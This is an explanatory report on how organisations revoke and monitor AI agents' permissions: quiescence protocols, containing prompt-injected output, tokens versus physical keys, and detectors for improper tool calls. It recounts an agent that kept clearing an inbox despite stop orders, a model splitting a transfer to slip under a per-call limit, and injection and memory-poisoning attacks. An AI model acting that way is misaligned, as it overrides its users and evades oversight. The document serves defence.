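Asking a language model to work out from past events whether a permission still holds is risky. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases that looked the same at present but required opposite answers after a revocation. With a short extract from the event history, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers also supplied a trusted decision to allow or deny the action, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. The authorization server should make this decision and the gateway should enforce it, without relying on the agent's memory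 of who granted what.

### Confirming that nothing remains

Even with the right list of agents, the manager needs to know when the withdrawal is complete. Zhu and Wang define *root-scoped quiescence* for this purpose. A *root* is an original grant from which other permissions derive, and the system is quiescent for that root when no registered service can start a new action under it. Other work may continue. Their protocol has four main steps:

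1. **Make the cut.** The authorization server permanently retires the current version of the grant and issues nothing more under it. At the same moment it fixes the list of services to check and messages in transit.
2. **Install a fence at each service.** The service refuses every later action that relies on the retired grant. It has to check at the last point where it can still refuse, because a check at the start would miss a job that the service had already scheduled.
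3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique identifier, and the receiving service must report that it accepted, refused or let the message expire. If it accepted the message, someone must also account for the work that followed.
4. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report on what it found, and a separate program checks whether the reports are complete and agree with each other.

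The cut alone cannot stop the queued email, as the times in this example show:

| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10:59:58 | The agent queues two emails | Both are in transit |
| 11:00:00 | The authorization server makes the cut | It issues no new authority under the grant |
| 11:00:02 | The mail service accepts email 1 | The email goes out, and the service must account for it |
| 11:00:04 | The mail service installs its fence | It will refuse anything that arrives later under the grant |
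| 11:00:09 | Email 2 reaches the mail service | The service refuses it |

The protocol tracks individual messages because work can remain unfinished even when two services each give a correct report. The agent's machine may report that it has nothing left to send just after sending a message, and the mail service may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Comparing the totals sent and received is not enough either, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel each other out.

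The result is one of three outcomes:

- **Quiescent:** every service has a fence, and the reports account for all earlier actions and messages. Email 1 does not prevent this outcome if the mail service has a receipt showing that it accepted the email before the fence.
- **Not quiescent:** the reports reveal something that can still act, such as a scheduled email or a message with no final receipt.
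- **Indeterminate:** the evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because a service did not answer.

Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate result into a quiescent one. If an outside service cannot list its pending jobs, block them or prove that they have expired, the manager has the same evidence whether or not an email is still queued there. A missing log entry creates the same uncertainty for an auditor.

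Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases, and all 17 results matched what they had specified in advance. Six cases ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate, so a matching result doesn't always mean that the prototype achieved quiescence. The other six cases covered cancellation without the protocol and attempts to misuse the records.

The most informative cases used an action that a worker program had already scheduled. The action still took effect in both trials with cancellation alone and in the one trial with a cut but no fence. Adding a fence to the cut prevented this. The service refused the action in both trials, and also when the system restarted or when a program tried to act on an outdated copy of the records. A separately written checker matched all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to break the rules.

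The tests used no outside service, and their "effects" were harmless entries in a file. They support the logic of the protocol but not its use with a commercial mail service, which would have to provide the fence and the receipts. The mathematical proof also assumes that the firm has listed every route through which the agent's work can take effect. If the firm forgot a scheduler, a quiescent result would be wrong, and a service that stays offline could prevent that result indefinitely.

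### When other agents have read the bad output

Withdrawing an agent's permission, with or without quiescence, does not help when the danger has spread to other agents with their own valid permissions. Suppose the summariser reads a planted instruction and writes a false deadline into its summary. A scheduling agent reads the summary and emails the lawyer about the deadline. Revoking the summariser's access does not stop the scheduling agent from sending more emails based on the false deadline.

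Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, describe a system for stopping such spread without shutting everything down. It works as follows:

1. Software on each machine records which agent read which output, and every action has to pass through a gateway.
2. When an alert identifies a faulty output, a controller follows the records forward to every agent that read it, directly or through another agent.
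3. The controller pauses those agents or blocks particular actions, while the rest continue.

Some blocks are reversible *holds*, for example on a task or a queued message. Others permanently revoke a grant or a credential. A hold is useful while an investigator checks an alert, because the task can resume if the alert was false.

The researchers tested Airlock on a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule, which affected the assistant's answers and its commands to a desk lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The table gives the averages over five runs when the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work:

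| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Answers affected by the fault | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the affected team of agents | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, pausing every affected agent | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, blocking only the lamp permission | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

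Blocking the schedule came too late because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all devices also stopped the healthy automation. Stopping the team, however, did as well on these measures as Airlock's full pause, because the team happened to contain all the affected agents. Airlock's narrower option kept the assistant available to users, who then received answers affected by the fault. The researchers had classed those answers as acceptable, but that would be wrong for legal advice.

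The ranking depends on when the alert comes. When it came before the assistant had read the schedule, simply blocking the schedule prevented every faulty lamp command and kept all 45 answers correct. Airlock's two options also prevented the commands but preserved an average of only nine correct answers. A firm that can catch a bad output before anyone reads it should block it at that point.

The evidence for Airlock is stronger in the wider tests, which covered 1,832 runs on a test system, 161 in a physical smart home and 24,266 simulation records. In the main tests, Airlock blocked every faulty device action after the alert. It also preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that let no faulty actions through. But Airlock has to act before a command reaches its device, and its own messages to the busiest site sometimes took more than two seconds. It therefore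 bases its plans on blocks that should arrive in time.

Airlock starts from an alert. It assumes that the alert identifies the right source and that agents do not deliberately evade its records. If the scheduling agent receives the false deadline through a private chat that Airlock doesn't monitor, the controller can't trace the deadline to that agent.

### Undoing what the agent has already done

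Revoking a permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done. That requires a new action, which is why Zhu and Wang exclude reversal from quiescence. If the agent created a calendar entry, someone can delete it. If it emailed the folder to a stranger, the firm can only try to limit the harm, for example by asking the stranger to delete the folder.

Correcting an agent's earlier action requires its own permission. An agent that has just lost the right to send email cannot email an apology for an earlier message, and restoring that right would reopen the risk. It is safer for a person or a separate account to send the correction under a new grant that covers only that message. The firm also needs a record of which actions took effect before the withdrawal was enforced, or it won't know what to correct.

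Revocation also does not erase what the agent has learned. The text of the client's folder may remain in the model's context, in a summary or in a sub-agent's memory after the agent loses the right to read the folder. To stop the agent from using that text, the firm has to delete the copies it can find and block the channels the agent could use to send the text.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent can bring back permissions that have been withdrawn. A snapshot from 10:00 may contain a token and a grant that the manager withdrew at 11:00. Zhu and Wang's design for self-modifying agents therefore treats a restored version as a new agent, even if its code is identical. It needs a new authorization, and it does not regain any budget that the earlier version spent. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, but it does not verify who is calling it. A real system would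 need that check before relying on the restored agent's new identity.

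## How do digital permissions differ from keys, badges and switches?

If the consulting firm kept the client's folder on paper in a locked room, the manager could end an employee's access by taking back his key. If she knew that nobody had copied it, she would know that he could no longer open the door. But when the example agent's harness deletes its access token, the deletion doesn't prove that the agent's access has ended, because any other copy of the token still works.

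The table compares an agent's access token with a metal key and a networked badge, which is an electronic card that opens doors connected to a central system.

| | Metal key | Networked badge | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Takes a blank key and a few minutes | Easy or impractical, depending on what the reader checks | Takes an instant |
| Simultaneous uses | One door per copy | One door per card | Many programs at once, unless the service limits them |
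| Speed | Walking pace | Walking pace | Up to many calls a second |
| Distance | At the door | Close to the reader | Anywhere with a network connection |
| Fineness of limits | Every door that the key fits, at any hour | Chosen doors and hours | Chosen actions, and also recipients and documents if the enforcement point checks them |
| Traces left | None | Which card opened which door, and when | Each call, if a component records it |
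| Cost of withdrawal | Collecting every copy or changing the lock | One change in a database, then a wait until the doors have it | One request, then a wait until every enforcement point refuses the token |
| Power or network failure | Still works | Depends on the door's stored list and on whether the lock opens or stays shut without power | The agent may stop, or a gateway may rely on old information |

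### The differences that matter most for agents

Someone can copy a token without taking it from its holder, so the firm has to revoke the permission at the component that checks it. Likewise, a manager who suspects that someone has copied a metal key has to change the lock, and everyone else who uses the door then needs a new key. When a firm replaces a secret that several agents share, every agent that should keep its access needs the new secret.

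A metal key also limits its user without any written rules. A thief has to travel to the building, can open only one door at a time, and may meet a guard or a colleague on the way. Someone who steals a token can use it from another country, in several programs at once, without meeting anyone. When the firm gives an agent work that people used to do in a locked room, it loses these limits and has to replace them with explicit ones, such as a cap on the number of calls or a rule that the token works only from the firm's network.

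Digital permissions can be much more precise, however. A lock controls who enters the room but not which folders they read there. A gateway can check every email and allow only the signed contract to go to the lawyer. The firm loses this precision if it grants the broad scope `email.send` and checks nothing else, because that scope lets the agent send any email to anyone.

Ho, Leung and colleagues note in *Smart Locks* that a traditional door lock keeps no record of who used it, and that most homeowners can withdraw a key from a malicious person only by re-keying or replacing the lock. A badge system can record which card opened a door, but not whether its owner was carrying it or whether a second person followed the cardholder in. Similarly, when a person can also use an agent's account, an auditor may have difficulty telling whether the agent or the person acted.

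### A badge is a digital permission with a door attached

The contrast between physical and digital permissions mostly disappears once a door has a card reader. US federal employees carry a smart card called a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card. The US standards agency NIST covers its use at doors in a guideline by Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues (2018), *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, which classes door systems as IT systems that need the same protection as others. With the method that the guideline recommends for ordinary doors, entry works as follows:

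1. The reader sends the card a *challenge*, a piece of data for the card to sign.
2. The card signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The door system verifies the signature and checks that the issuer has not revoked the card.
4. The system compares the card's identifier with the list of people who may use this door, and unlocks it if there is a match.

Steps 1 to 3 authenticate the card, and step 4 authorizes its holder. The card is also harder to copy than an ordinary token. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to copy a card's identifier but not its private key, so a copy fails at any door that uses the challenge. A copy does work at some older doors, which check only the identifier. Designers can protect access tokens similarly by tying each one to a private key, without which a stolen token is useless.

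The guideline recommends storing permissions in the door system rather than on the card, because permissions are hard to update or revoke when they are stored on a card that someone carries around. Self-contained access tokens have the same weakness.

Door systems can also take time to act on a revocation. Checking a card with its issuer can be noticeably slow, and the door may have no connection, so the system may keep a local copy of each card's status. A revoked card stays listed as valid in that copy until the next update. Ferraiolo and colleagues say in their guideline that updates should happen at least once every 24 hours. If the system updates at 08:00 each day and the issuer revokes a card at 09:00, the card could open doors for another 23 hours. The guideline therefore suggests that the local office also remove the person's access directly, which takes effect sooner. For the most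 sensitive areas, it suggests that agencies consider checking with the issuer every time someone uses a card.

A day's delay in revoking access is much more dangerous with an agent than with a door. Someone whose badge still works can walk through a limited number of doors in 24 hours, whereas an agent that makes ten calls a second could make 864,000 calls.

Door systems can also base access on a person's earlier movements. For example, a system can open an inner door only if the cardholder recently passed through the outer one. A gateway that checks an agent's previous tool calls works similarly.

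### How news of a cancelled card reaches an offline lock

Many hotel room locks run on batteries and have no network connection, so the front desk cannot cancel a card remotely when a guest leaves. According to the travel site View from the Wing, a typical room lock stores the last valid key number it read. Suppose the departing guest's card has number 41 and the next guest's has number 42. When the next guest first uses card 42, the lock stores the new number and stops accepting card 41. Until then, card 41 can still open the door unless it has expired or a staff member has updated the lock by hand.

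In some hotel key card systems, the new guest revokes the previous guest's access by using her own card in the lock. *Verifying a Hotel Key Card System* (Nipkow, 2006) proves, for a mathematical model of such a system, that a guest can be sure nobody else can enter her room if she follows a certain policy with her key cards.

Replacing the old number with a new one works only if one guest at a time should have access. A hotel lounge has to admit many guests at once, so a new guest's card can't cancel everyone else's. As a result, View from the Wing explains, old cards can keep opening shared doors long after check-out. One reader of the site avoided this at his own hotel by making every permission on a card expire at 12:21 p.m. on the day of departure. SecureIDNews' *A KEY component to campus access control?* lists several manufacturers that sell hotel-style locks to colleges. With these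 locks, a student who loses a card may have to wait for someone to update the lock.

Phone-operated home locks have the same problem in a less obvious form. Ho and colleagues examined five of them in 2016. Four had no internet connection and relied on users' phones to relay changes from the manufacturer's server. When an owner revoked a guest's access to one of these four, the Danalock, the server sent the change to the guest's phone. If that phone was offline, the lock never received the change and continued to admit the guest, even though the owner's app reported that the revocation had succeeded. The lock also sent its usage records through the guest's phone, so the guest's visits could be missing from the log.

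The fifth lock, Lockitron, had its own connection, and the manufacturer's server checked every request. Guests whose access had been revoked could not get in, but if the server failed, the owner could be locked out too, unless she had the metal key that all five locks still accepted. A lock that loses its connection cannot guarantee both access and up-to-date permissions. The same is true of a gateway that has lost contact with the authorization server.

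Ho and colleagues propose that any user's phone should bring the lock a signed list of permissions each time it opens the door, numbered so that no one can use an older list. A former guest could get in only until the next honest user came home. The lock would also keep its own log entries until the server confirmed receiving them. In a small test of another lock, Viderberg (2019), in *Vulnerability Report Glue Smart Lock State Consistency Attack*, also found that an expired guest permission could still open the door, but only when the lock was not paired with its network hub.

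Sending a revocation to a device may not be enough to end a user's access. *Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2022) examined ten devices that rely on phones for their connection, most of them locks, and found serious flaws in all ten. On some, a temporary user could keep access permanently after the device received the revocation. The manufacturer's server stored each user's identity, role and permissions, but the device often stored only a secret credential and a few details about it. When manufacturers translated the server's rules into this simpler form, they could lose information the device needed to remove the right person. Four manufacturers had fixed their flaws by the time the paper appeared.

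The same thing could happen at the firm's gateway. Suppose the manager withdraws access from "employee 207's agent" but the gateway stores only the fingerprints of tokens. Unless the gateway can reliably match the agent to its tokens, it will receive the revocation but the agent will continue to send email. The firm should test a revocation by trying to use the withdrawn permission instead of relying on a confirmation on the manager's screen.

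### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could stop an AI agent only at the computer running it. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she said so, but it began clearing the inbox anyway.

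Yue twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but it did not. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. The promise did not restrict what the agent could do.

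These accounts all rest on what Yue herself published, so repetition by other outlets adds little evidence. They also differ on the damage. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, writes that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it attempted to delete emails. The incident record and Yue's own post agree on the main point, that she had to stop the agent at the machine.

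Yue says the agent lost her instruction during *context compaction*, when a harness shortens earlier text to make room for more. This is plausible, and it shows the weakness of a limit that exists only as text in the model's context. A stop order sent by chat is also only text, so the harness may hold it back until the current step ends, or the model may read it and carry on. Ending the processes worked because it did not depend on the model.

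A narrower permission would have been safer than a faster way to stop the agent. The agent needed permission to change the accounts it was archiving, but it only needed to read the extra inbox. With a read-only token for that inbox, it could still have made its suggestions, but the mail service would have rejected every deletion, and Yue would not have needed to reach the Mac mini in time.

### What a physical stop reaches

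Unlike a key, a switch works for anyone who can reach it. That is useful in an emergency, when the person nearest to the danger may not have the right credential. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that one human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function without disabling other protection, such as the release of trapped people. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset must not restart the machine.

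The standard covers machines, but its requirements are a good test of a software stop button. A chat message to the example agent fails because it doesn't override anything. A block at the gateway comes closer to passing if it refuses all of the agent's calls until the manager lifts it, and if lifting it doesn't automatically release the emails the agent tried to send in the meantime.

ISO uses the term *span of control* for the part of the machinery that a particular emergency stop affects, and requires that people can identify it at the button. The span of control of a computer's power cable is harder to see. The table applies several physical measures to an agent that runs on an office computer and may also control a machine.

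| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the agent's processes | The harness on that computer | Sub-agents and queued emails elsewhere; the harness too, if another program restarts it |
| Unplugging the computer | Every program on it, once any battery is disconnected | Work that other computers or services have already accepted |
| Isolating it from the network | New calls to outside services | Changes to files on the computer, and jobs already running elsewhere |
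| Pressing a machine's emergency stop | The dangerous movements within its span of control | The agent, its other tools, and machines outside that span |
| Lockout | The machine's energy supply | The agent and everything that has another supply |
| Tagout | Nothing by itself | Everything, if someone or something ignores the warning |

Unplugging a computer is the most certain way to stop a program running on it, but if the agent runs in a cloud provider's data centre, nobody at the firm can do that, and the manager has to rely on the provider's controls. Cutting the power also erases anything held only in the computer's memory, including log entries that the harness had not yet saved. Network isolation preserves that evidence and, for the example agent, prevents new emails from leaving. But it also cuts off administrators who control the computer remotely, and it has to cover any wireless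 or mobile connection as well as the cable.

*Lockout* protects people while they repair or clean a machine. A worker disconnects the machine from its energy supply, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key, so nobody can turn the power back on while the worker's hands are inside. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start-up, so it can't replace lockout. *Tagout* uses a warning label instead of the padlock. The label may be enough for colleagues who walk past the switch, but a remote agent that can operate the switch will not see it, so workers need the padlock if an agent can start the machine.

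A stopped agent can start again unexpectedly. Many computers automatically restart a program after it fails, and a colleague who doesn't know about the problem may start the agent by hand. After ending the processes, the manager should also withdraw the grant. An agent that restarts without valid credentials can do much less harm, although it may still use anything on the computer that doesn't require them.

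### Agents that operate doors and machines

When an agent controls a lock or a machine, its digital permission has physical effects. If the agent unlocks the office for the wrong visitor, revoking its permission stops it from unlocking the door again, but the visitor is already inside. The door may also stay unlocked, because the agent can no longer operate the lock.

Such mistakes can happen without an attacker or a faulty credential. Some of the locks that Ho and colleagues studied opened automatically when the owner's phone came near. In one test, with one of these locks, an August, on the back door, a researcher left home and returned through the front door. The back door unlocked in all ten trials. The phone had permission to open it each time, but the software treated the phone's proximity as a sign that the owner wanted to enter through that door. An agent that infers from a calendar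 entry that a visitor has arrived could make a similar error.

Stopping a machine can itself be dangerous. ISO distinguishes a *category 0* stop, which immediately cuts power to the moving parts, from a *category 1* stop, which brings them to a controlled halt before cutting the power. Which is safer depends on the machine. If an agent is directing a robot arm holding a heavy object, cutting the power might make the arm drop it, while revoking only the agent's token might leave the arm carrying out its last command. The firm has to decide beforehand what the machine should do when commands stop arriving, and program that response into the machine's controller, where the agent cannot change it.

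ISO forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. For an agent that operates machinery, those safeguards include hardware limits on speed and force, and guards that keep people away from moving parts. Both work even if the agent has a valid permission and nobody has noticed a problem.

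## How is unusual access noticed while it is happening?

A person or a program has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can suspend an agent or revoke its permission. These measures differ from a guard around a machine, which protects people even when nobody has noticed a fault.

In a 2026 survey by Delinea, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, fewer than one in five organisations detected their most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended access while it was happening. Detection often took a day or longer. About 51% of organisations checked AI access against their policy in real time, and 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. These findings are self-reported, and Delinea has a commercial interest in them because it sells software that controls such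 access.

### A live list of agents

A firm has to know which agents are running before it can tell whether one is behaving unusually. A live list should show each agent's owner, current task and current permissions, along with the times of its last tool call and last heartbeat. A *heartbeat* is a short signal that the harness sends at regular intervals, say once a minute, to show that it is still running. The permissions should come from the authorization server and the last tool call from the gateway, because a faulty harness could report either wrongly.

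The owner is the person who can say whether an odd-looking action was legitimate. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Ben Beath of the technology firm Avanade says there is often no real answer as to whom to contact when an agent breaks.

Some agents will be missing from the list because employees started them without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a program that searches employees' computers for such agents, and no single kind of evidence revealed all of them. Network traffic, for instance, does not expose an agent whose model runs on the computer itself. The program flagged none of nine harmless test episodes, but version 0.3.0 had mistaken an ordinary process for an agent because the process's settings contained the address of a language-model service.

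Silence from a listed agent can mean several things, and comparing heartbeats with tool calls helps to tell them apart:

| Heartbeats | Tool calls at the gateway | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | Arriving | The agent is working, properly or not |
| Arriving | None | It is idle, waiting for approval, or using a route around the gateway |
| None | None | It has finished, the harness has crashed, or the network has failed |
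| None | Arriving | The heartbeat program has failed, or someone else is using the agent's token |

The last combination should trigger an immediate alert. The third is less safe than it looks, because emails the agent queued earlier may still go out.

### Six ways to notice an improper email

Programs can watch an agent's calls in several ways. The table gives one example of each for the agent that is allowed to email a client's documents to one lawyer.

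| Method | What would raise an alert | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The recipient is not the lawyer | It misses a confidential memo sent to the lawyer |
| Rate or volume limit | The agent sends more than 20 documents in a day | It misses a single damaging document |
| Learned baseline | The agent opens 80 files when it usually opens five | A new but legitimate task looks unusual |
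| Sequence check | The agent sends a document before anyone has approved it | The order can be right and the document wrong |
| Decoy credential | The agent uses a fake password planted in the folder | The agent may never touch the decoy |
| Model that reads the log | The email does not fit the employee's request | The model may classify ordinary work as an attack |

These methods also differ in when they run. A check that runs before the call takes effect can stop the email, but a program that reads the log afterwards can only help prevent the next one.

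Fixed rules are the easiest detection method to understand. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 20 of them in simulated finance, healthcare, education and legal work. Each rule is a short program that checks a tool's name and arguments and returns yes or no. One kind checks for an unapproved external recipient. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

A badly chosen rule does much worse. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) found that a check on recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts. An alert for every external email would be just as useless for the example agent, whose job is to email an outside lawyer. The rule should instead take the permitted address from the grant.

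### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

An agent can defeat the purpose of a rule while following it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model with a limit of $1,000 per transaction had to make a $2,000 correction. Without tools, it replied that it could not transfer the money, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000, both of which a check on each call would have allowed.

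The example agent could do the same with documents. If the firm allows five attachments per email, the agent can send a folder of 100 files in 20 emails. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the total number of attachments, a kind of limit that Surapani and colleagues found lacking in current systems. Like a call budget, this limit must cover every sub-agent. It must also carry over from one session to the next.

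Sequence checks look at the order of calls as well as their number. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language in which a call may proceed only if the agent's complete history, plus the new call, could be the start of a permitted sequence. The policy can also carry values from one step to the next. For the example agent, a permitted sequence might be:

1. Read document $D$.
2. Obtain approval to send $D$ to recipient $R$.
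3. Send $D$ to $R$.

If the agent gets approval for the contract and then tries to send the memo, the value of $D$ no longer matches and the gateway blocks the memo. Someone has to list the permitted sequences in advance, but an agent that chooses its tools as it works may use them in a harmless order that nobody foresaw.

A cruder sequence check would look for an agent that reads information and then sends an email. Leong tested a detector that was meant to find *memory poisoning*, in which an attacker plants false instructions in an agent's stored memory, but that turned out to do nearly the same thing as this check. Leong ran it on 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, in which agents looked up facts such as meeting times and emailed an update to their team. Depending on the model, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of the sessions, including every session in which the agent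 looked something up before sending, as the example agent does in every task. Leong has since withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

A learned baseline can reveal gradual changes that break no rule. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated an agent whose borderline calls rose from 20% to 75% of its total, though it never made a forbidden call. In another simulation, the agent delegated work down a chain that grew from one level to five, still below the limit of ten. A measure of distance from the agent's early behaviour detected both changes, but the simulated behaviour started out steadier than a real agent's would.

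An agent's tool calls vary from run to run, even when nothing is wrong. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found signs of behavioural drift, such as departing from a plan or alternating between the same actions, in 78% of ordinary runs on one set of programming tasks and 86% on another. An alert for every such sign would go off in most of these runs.

A baseline from one kind of work can also mislead when applied to another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that failed without reporting an error. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones in airline tasks but slightly shorter in retail tasks, so a program that learned from the airline runs to predict failure when a run is long would make the wrong prediction in retail.

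A detector's accuracy can also depend on who the agent is talking to. Naagarajan and Streif measured detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One detector compared the text of each run with the text of successful runs and scored 0.805. When they changed only the model that played the customer, its score fell to 0.547. A detector that used the agent model's internal states did not lose accuracy, but a firm that rents its model from a provider may not have access to those states.

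*MI9* (2025) proposes a separate baseline for each goal, so that a change of task does not look like misuse. The consulting firm could keep one for emailing contracts and another for preparing quarterly summaries. A new goal has no history, so the system borrows a baseline from agents with similar goals or starts with cautious thresholds. However, splitting the history leaves fewer runs for each baseline. The firm also has to check the early runs by other means, because the program learns to treat any misuse in them as normal.

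### Decoys that an honest agent may also use

A decoy credential has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it should be a strong warning. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that puts fake credentials in the text the model reads and keeps the real ones in a separate store used by the software that runs the tools. The agent can do its work without needing a credential from that text.

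A decoy's placement strongly affects whether an attacking agent touches it. In the first experiment in *Optional Traps*, a badly configured web page exposed a real key to an attacking agent, while decoys were elsewhere on the server. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the protected records in six calls.

The researcher then put a decoy key where the real one had been. In 19 of 20 sessions, the agent used the decoy and the gateway blocked it. No records left the server in any of the 20 sessions, but none left in another 20 sessions in which the researcher had only closed the faulty page. Closing the page was therefore enough to protect the records, though the decoy also identified the attacker.

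Decoys can also catch an agent doing legitimate work. In a later test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched and used the decoy instead and lost its access. The assumption that only attackers touch decoys is less reliable with language models, which may try any credential that looks useful. All of these tests used small models in a laboratory, so they show that the mistake can happen but not how often it would in a firm.

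### Tests on tool-call logs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, tested a detector that learns from normal runs recorded at a gateway. It works in three steps:

1. It divides each normal run into short units of related calls and learns their usual order.
2. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that a patient with knee pain goes to orthopaedics.
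3. For a new run, the detector first checks the order of the calls and then whether the conditions hold.

The dataset covers a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. In a separate exercise at a technology company, testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 runs in which the testers had disturbed the sequence of calls.

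In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several detectors on sessions labelled as normal or attacked. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed a tool's input, output, or both. A second dataset, ATBench, has 502 normal and 497 attacked sessions, which are shorter and involve subtler attacks.

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to read and classify activity logs. The test used 30 logs, half of them malicious.

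| Test | Improper runs detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 96.3% | About 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 93.3% | About 7% |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% |
| Del Rosario, model reading logs | 60% (9 of 15) | 67% (10 of 15) |

The TraceAegis rows show results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. Their false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's reported precision, recall and accuracy. The Zavrak rows show results for the method with the highest AUROC on each dataset.

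Zavrak's results depend heavily on what the detector can read. Its AUROC on RAS-Eval was 0.64 when it had only the tool names, the response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments, and 0.975 when it had the text of the arguments and responses. A firm that keeps this text out of its logs for privacy therefore loses most of the detector's ability.

Attacks that changed only a tool's input were the hardest to find. In one breakdown, a detector caught 37% of them, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both input and output. Replacing the lawyer's address with a stranger's changes only the input, and a fixed rule would catch it every time. Zavrak's detector also classifies a session only after it has ended, so it can support an investigation but can't stop the email. All the RAS-Eval attacks involved a single agent model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may partly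 have learned to recognise that model's style.

The model that Del Rosario trained labelled ten of the 15 harmless logs malicious and the other five suspicious. One of the ten showed an agent that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed a report, which is close to the example agent's normal work. Del Rosario attributes the errors to training data that consisted mostly of attacks. The model also answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security correctly, so a good score on such questions is poor evidence that a model can monitor an agent.

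Other models that read logs vary widely in accuracy. In *AgentForesight* (2026), which concerns failures at ordinary tasks, general-purpose models raised false alarms on 43% to 98% of runs without failures, compared with 2.4% for a model trained for the job. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which used conventional computer logs, Llama 3.1 8B found 45 of 51 anomalies and raised two false alarms in 24 normal cases, while the security program Wazuh found 16 and raised one false alarm. A firm should test any such model on its own agents' ordinary work, since error rates from one kind of log don't carry over to another.

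### A thousand false alerts a day

In most of these tests, at least about half the runs are bad. Improper calls are rare in a working firm, so a much larger share of the same detector's alerts would be false alarms there.

Suppose a large firm's agents make a million calls a day, ten of them improper. Suppose its detector catches 99% of improper calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of proper ones, which is far better than the results in the table above.

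| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Improper | 10 | About 10 |
| Proper | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

The staff receive about 1,010 alerts, and roughly one in a hundred is real. In general, if $b$ is the share of calls that are improper, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$P = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)}$$

Raising $d$ from 99% to 100% barely changes the result. For half the alerts to be real, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its original value. Leong uses the same formula to calculate that at most 3.85% of the memory-poisoning detector's alerts would be real if one session in a hundred were an attack.

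When real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Security staff have long known this as the *base-rate problem*. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large security centre were linked to real attacks. People who see thousands of false alerts may stop examining them carefully and miss a real one.

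A firm can set its alert threshold by how many alerts its staff can handle. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes this as choosing the threshold that catches the most improper calls while keeping the false-alarm rate within a fixed limit. If the staff can investigate 50 false alerts a day from a million calls, the limit is 0.005%. A stricter threshold misses more improper calls, so the firm should not rely on alerts to stop actions that a fixed rule can prevent.

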